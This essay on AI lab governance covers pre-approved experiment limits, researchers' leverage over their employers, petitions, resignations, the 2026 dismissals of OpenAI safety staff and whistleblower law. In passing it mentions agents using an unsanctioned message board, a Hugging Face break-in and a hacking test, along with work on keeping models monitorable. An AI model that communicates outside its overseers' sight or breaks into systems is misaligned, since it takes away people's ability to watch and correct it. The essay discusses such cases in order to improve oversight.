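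US nuclear regulation treats some experiments more lightly than the launch of a power station. The Atomic Energy Act requires the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors consistent with public safety and security, so that varied research can go on. Another federal rule lets the operator of a licensed reactor run some tests and experiments without prior approval, as long as they stay within the limits of the safety analysis the regulator has already seen. Experiments outside those limits need the regulator's approval.

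An AI company could likewise approve a class of experiments in advance, specifying which models researchers may use, which tools and network access the models may have, and which safeguards must stay on. Researchers could then run any experiment within those limits without further review. If 5% of the 2,000 experiments fell outside them, reviewers would have 100 a month to examine, and two people could spend about three hours on each.

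The limits would have to be in writing, since most of the students at Texas Tech had never heard of the limit they were working under. Automated monitoring would also have to check that experiments stayed within the limits, because a model may do something its researcher didn't plan. Whoever sets the limits shouldn't need the results, because someone who does will tend to loosen the limits whenever an important experiment would exceed them.

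Even a good system would slow some research, including research on safety. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused work case by case and moved safety and alignment projects into the new secure environments first. A head of research under pressure to finish the next model might have chosen a different order.

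## Researchers as a check on their employers

An AI company's safety staff may report to the executive whose project they are judging, but that executive also depends on researchers who can complain, resign or talk to outsiders. These researchers can't formally stop a launch, but they see a model's faults long before a customer or regulator could, and they are expensive to replace. Some also have an audience on social media and friends at the organisations that test AI models. The academic habit of speaking freely can therefore work as informal oversight if the employer tolerates it.

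### From a private worry to a changed policy

A researcher first has to notice something odd and realise that it matters. They usually then talk to a colleague or manager, and if the manager fixes the problem, people outside the company may never hear about it. Otherwise the researcher can go to a senior executive, a board member, an outside expert or the press, or threaten to leave. Executives then weigh the consequences of giving in against those of refusing. If they give in, someone still has to check later that they kept their word.

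The process can stop at any of these points. It stopped near the beginning at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team saw agents using an unsanctioned message board and the company missed its chance to act.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms that month, Sam Altman abandoned the policy and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo had already resigned and couldn't threaten to leave, so the change came from his willingness to lose the money and from the publicity.

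In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers wanted companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three pioneers of AI research, endorsed the letter. About half the signers stayed anonymous, presumably because they feared retaliation.

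OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. These internal channels could help a worried employee, but the signers were asking about cases where the company had already heard the warning and done nothing.

Pay gives a rough idea of how much leverage the best-known researchers have. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for staff had pushed the most sought-after researchers' packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose some researchers want to delay a launch, and the delay would cost the company $40 million. Five of them would each cost $100 million to replace, and a refusal would raise each one's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of refusing is:

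5 × 0.1 × $100 million = $50 million

The company should agree to the delay. If each researcher would cost only $1 million to replace, more than 400 of them would have to be equally ready to leave to have the same effect. These numbers are invented, and executives don't usually calculate like this, but they do know whose resignation would hurt the company.

### Political influence at OpenAI and Anthropic

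Curi found that researchers influenced several of OpenAI's political decisions in 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California.

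OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but said its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Executives were also responding to safety incidents and a public backlash. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now regarded some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. These pressures make it hard to say how much the researchers contributed. Brockman's cancelled donation is the most convincing example, because the researchers had criticised that particular group, but he may have had other reasons for cancelling.

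All these decisions concerned politics. An auditing law may eventually make research safer, but cancelling a donation doesn't get an experiment monitored. Curi's evidence shows that researchers can change what their company publicly supports, but it is much less informative about whether they could have stopped the hacking test in June.

Researchers also had influence at Anthropic, where they complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in the year. Executives negotiating with the government at both Anthropic and OpenAI had to consider whether their own scientists would accept the result.

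### A petition that the executives signed

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but didn't ask for an immediate pause. They argued that companies and countries might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged any of them from slowing down alone.

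Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the petition's signature count on 28 July. The petition's own page lists 1,171 signatures, of which 394, about a third, came from OpenAI employees.

These employees had their bosses' support. Dario Amodei signed the petition, and so did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who rank OpenAI's research projects. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that both companies publicly supported it. A junior researcher at OpenAI took little risk by signing a petition that the chief research officer had also signed, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people would oppose their employer.

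The petition divided Meta's leadership. Mark Zuckerberg objected to it the same day, arguing that predictions of doom and centralised control were themselves more dangerous, but Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, had signed it. Critics cited by Huxiu suspected that leading companies wanted regulators to change the rules because they were losing their lead.

Still, it's unusual for executives to admit publicly that competition stops them from slowing down. Huxiu contrasts the petition with the 2023 call for a pause, which people outside the leading labs organised. A government can dismiss outsiders as uninformed more easily than it can dismiss the people who build the models. OpenAI paused some training the following month, but it attributed the pause to its models' abilities and behaviour, so there is little reason to credit the petition.

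### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a greater personal risk by resigning in September 2026 and publicly attacking the company's safety practices. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Coxon warned AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Curi, several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed these concerns.

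Public support from colleagues who stay at the company matters because a company can describe one departing employee as disgruntled. Those who stay are harder to dismiss that way, and they have more to lose. The fact that they agreed in public and then returned to work also suggests that Anthropic tolerated a good deal of dissent, at least from them.

That month Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. On 12 September, three days after Axios covered Coxon's criticism, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The resignation may have contributed to these promises, though both companies already had good reasons to invite outsiders in after the summer's break-ins.

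### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang co-led work on safety cases and had earlier led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied misalignment and had also worked on the investigation.

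Before joining OpenAI, they had worked together on a paper about chain-of-thought monitorability, the possibility of detecting a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

OpenAI said at first that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denying that they had knowingly worked outside their mandates. Each gave a different account of what had happened:

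- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his description of a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and the company was still developing its rules for such an investigation.
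- Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that he had discussed this with board members and top executives, consulted his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

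All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own attempt to agree limits on such designs with other companies. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to Chan, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

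In these statements, OpenAI didn't identify the information, the recipients or the rules. It also didn't say whether anyone had been harmed, whether the employees had been warned, or who made the final decision. Korbak mentioned METR in explaining the reason, but OpenAI didn't. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI objected to something specific that Korbak disclosed while talking to METR, but outsiders can't tell whether that's what happened.

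Both sides have reasons to present the facts in their own favour. OpenAI may also have been unable to publish details about former employees, so its silence doesn't prove that the accusations were weak. But much of the researchers' account is easy to check. IT should have a record of Wang's requests, and the managers Balesni consulted could say what they approved. An independent reviewer could check both without publishing secrets.

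Balesni went further on social media, writing that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. No public evidence proves that. OpenAI may instead have tightened its interpretation of the rules after the leak and punished people for conduct it had previously tolerated. That would be unfair to the employees, but it wouldn't be retaliation for their views on safety.

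The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an earlier case, the 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He and OpenAI disagreed about whether the document was confidential. Two years later, employees apparently still had no rule that would settle such a question in advance.

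*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites the October dismissals as evidence against letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't a neutral observer. But whether or not the dismissals were justified, staff who can't tell what the three dismissed employees did wrong may avoid legitimate conversations as well as forbidden ones.

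### When outside review meets information security

Safety researchers like to work with outsiders much as academics do. They share drafts, ask friends at other institutions to look at strange results, and explain things that never appear in official documents. This helps evaluators a great deal, because someone who receives only logs may not know which ones matter. Korbak and colleagues described such "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work as part of how safety research gets done.

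An information security team can't rely on this kind of trust. An employee who removes the sensitive details from a document also decides what is sensitive, and no one checks. The recipient might be honest but use an insecure computer. A competitor might also combine two harmless disclosures to uncover a secret. Security staff would want a record of what left the company and approval from someone other than the sender, much as a reviewer would want for a risky experiment.

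Balesni's work shows why the conflict is hard to avoid. Companies can't easily agree to limit unmonitorable models without discussing what kinds of model they might build, and those designs are among their most valuable secrets. A researcher may need to reveal details to convince rivals that the danger is real, but those details may give the rivals ideas for their own models.

The three researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, rather than leave everything to their judgement. Written rules would reduce employees' freedom in some ways, since violations would be easier to prove. But they would also let employees refuse an improper instruction, or show later that they had followed a proper one.

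A workable rule would list what staff may share without asking, such as published results and approved test data. To share anything else, an employee would need permission from someone outside both the product and research teams, who would have to answer in writing within, say, two days. Emergencies would need a faster route. The evaluator would need a separate right to ask for information directly, because otherwise the company could use the approval process to delay an embarrassing investigation.

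OpenAI set more formal terms in November, when it announced its first four embedded assessors. One was METR, which agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict it much more tightly, but the work continued. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI and could publicly explain the limits on their work.

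The terms restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

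It's reasonable to check what employees say, since they can be mistaken. But suppose someone tells an assessor that on-call staff ignored an alert because they were afraid of annoying a senior researcher. The logs would show the alert and the delay, but not the fear. The assessor would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing claim about itself, and asking might reveal who made the claim.

Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge to give outsiders access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers agreed. The programme is a real improvement on having no outsiders in the building, but it will be less useful for finding out why employees didn't act on something they knew.

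### Google DeepMind's ban on criticism

In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees petitioned their managers to remove a non-disparagement clause from their contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. The clause barred employees from criticising the company, even after they left. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, according to the article, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

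Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause after people left. It had begun removing the clause from new contracts but hadn't changed the existing ones. One anonymous employee suspected that an unenforceable clause was meant "to basically intimidate people".

A ban on criticism is much harder to defend than a duty of confidentiality. Confidentiality can keep a dangerous method or a flaw in another company's unpatched software from becoming public. A non-disparagement clause might bar an employee from calling a public safety report inadequate, even if the employee reveals nothing secret. If Google doesn't intend to use the clause against former staff, it would give up almost nothing by releasing them in writing. OpenAI had done this two years earlier.

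### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI employees who report concerns if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

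Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reports a problem. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Vague references to lost trust would probably not meet this demanding standard.

But the law doesn't cover many researchers, because their jobs don't include managing these risks. Journalists and private evaluators such as METR aren't on its list of permitted recipients. A report about a dangerous experiment might also not qualify if the likely harm fell below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it mainly protects reports of suspected illegal conduct.

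British law, which covers DeepMind's London staff, is broader in that it protects qualifying disclosures about dangers to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than those to an employer or regulator. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and the underlying directive allows public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when earlier reports haven't led to appropriate action.

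Whistleblower laws don't fit the OpenAI dismissals well. Korbak, Wang and Balesni didn't describe themselves as whistleblowers, and said they had been doing their normal jobs. The laws protect a person who reports a danger or a violation to an approved recipient. They offer little to a researcher who helps an outside evaluator every day and disagrees with the company over which details were confidential.

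### Why researchers are an unreliable check

Researchers' influence is itself unaccountable, because the public didn't choose them and can't remove them. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. Officials who dislike regulation may simply resent the researchers' views.

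Staff can also use their leverage against formal overseers, as OpenAI's employees did when they pushed the board to reinstate Altman in 2023. Many could sell shares in a forthcoming deal, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Researchers at AI companies commonly own shares in their employer, which makes them poor substitutes for an independent evaluator when a safety measure would reduce the company's value.

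Good researchers also disagree with one another, and an executive who hears conflicting advice can choose whichever is more convenient. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone with those views might support an international agreement and still approve the next launch. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, so safety staff were on both sides of that dispute.

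Researchers are unevenly protected because their bargaining power varies. A famous scientist can criticise the company on X without much risk. Junior researchers may see more, because they run the experiments, but they have less protection, and a foreign employee on an American H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The three at OpenAI lost their jobs despite their prominence, although it did ensure that people noticed.

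Resignations may also remove the people most willing to object. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The threat of leaving can make a complaint more effective, but if the people who care most about quality leave first, those who remain complain less. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to go, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The same day, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

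Whether an employee should stay or leave depends on what they can still do inside the company. Someone whose warnings lead to changes should probably stay, while someone who mainly makes the company look responsible might do more good at an evaluator or a university. Public resignations like Coxon's can draw attention that an internal memo would not, but each person can do it only once and then loses access to new evidence.

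AI may weaken even the best researchers' position, because a scientist is cheaper to replace if agents can do much of the work. In the earlier example, halving the cost of replacing the five star researchers reduces the expected loss from $50 million to $25 million, so the company would no longer agree to a $40 million delay. Agents might increase the value of the few people who can direct them, so a loss of leverage isn't certain. But researchers who want written rules on outside collaboration, or an end to lifetime bans on criticism, would be wise to negotiate while executives still worry about losing them.
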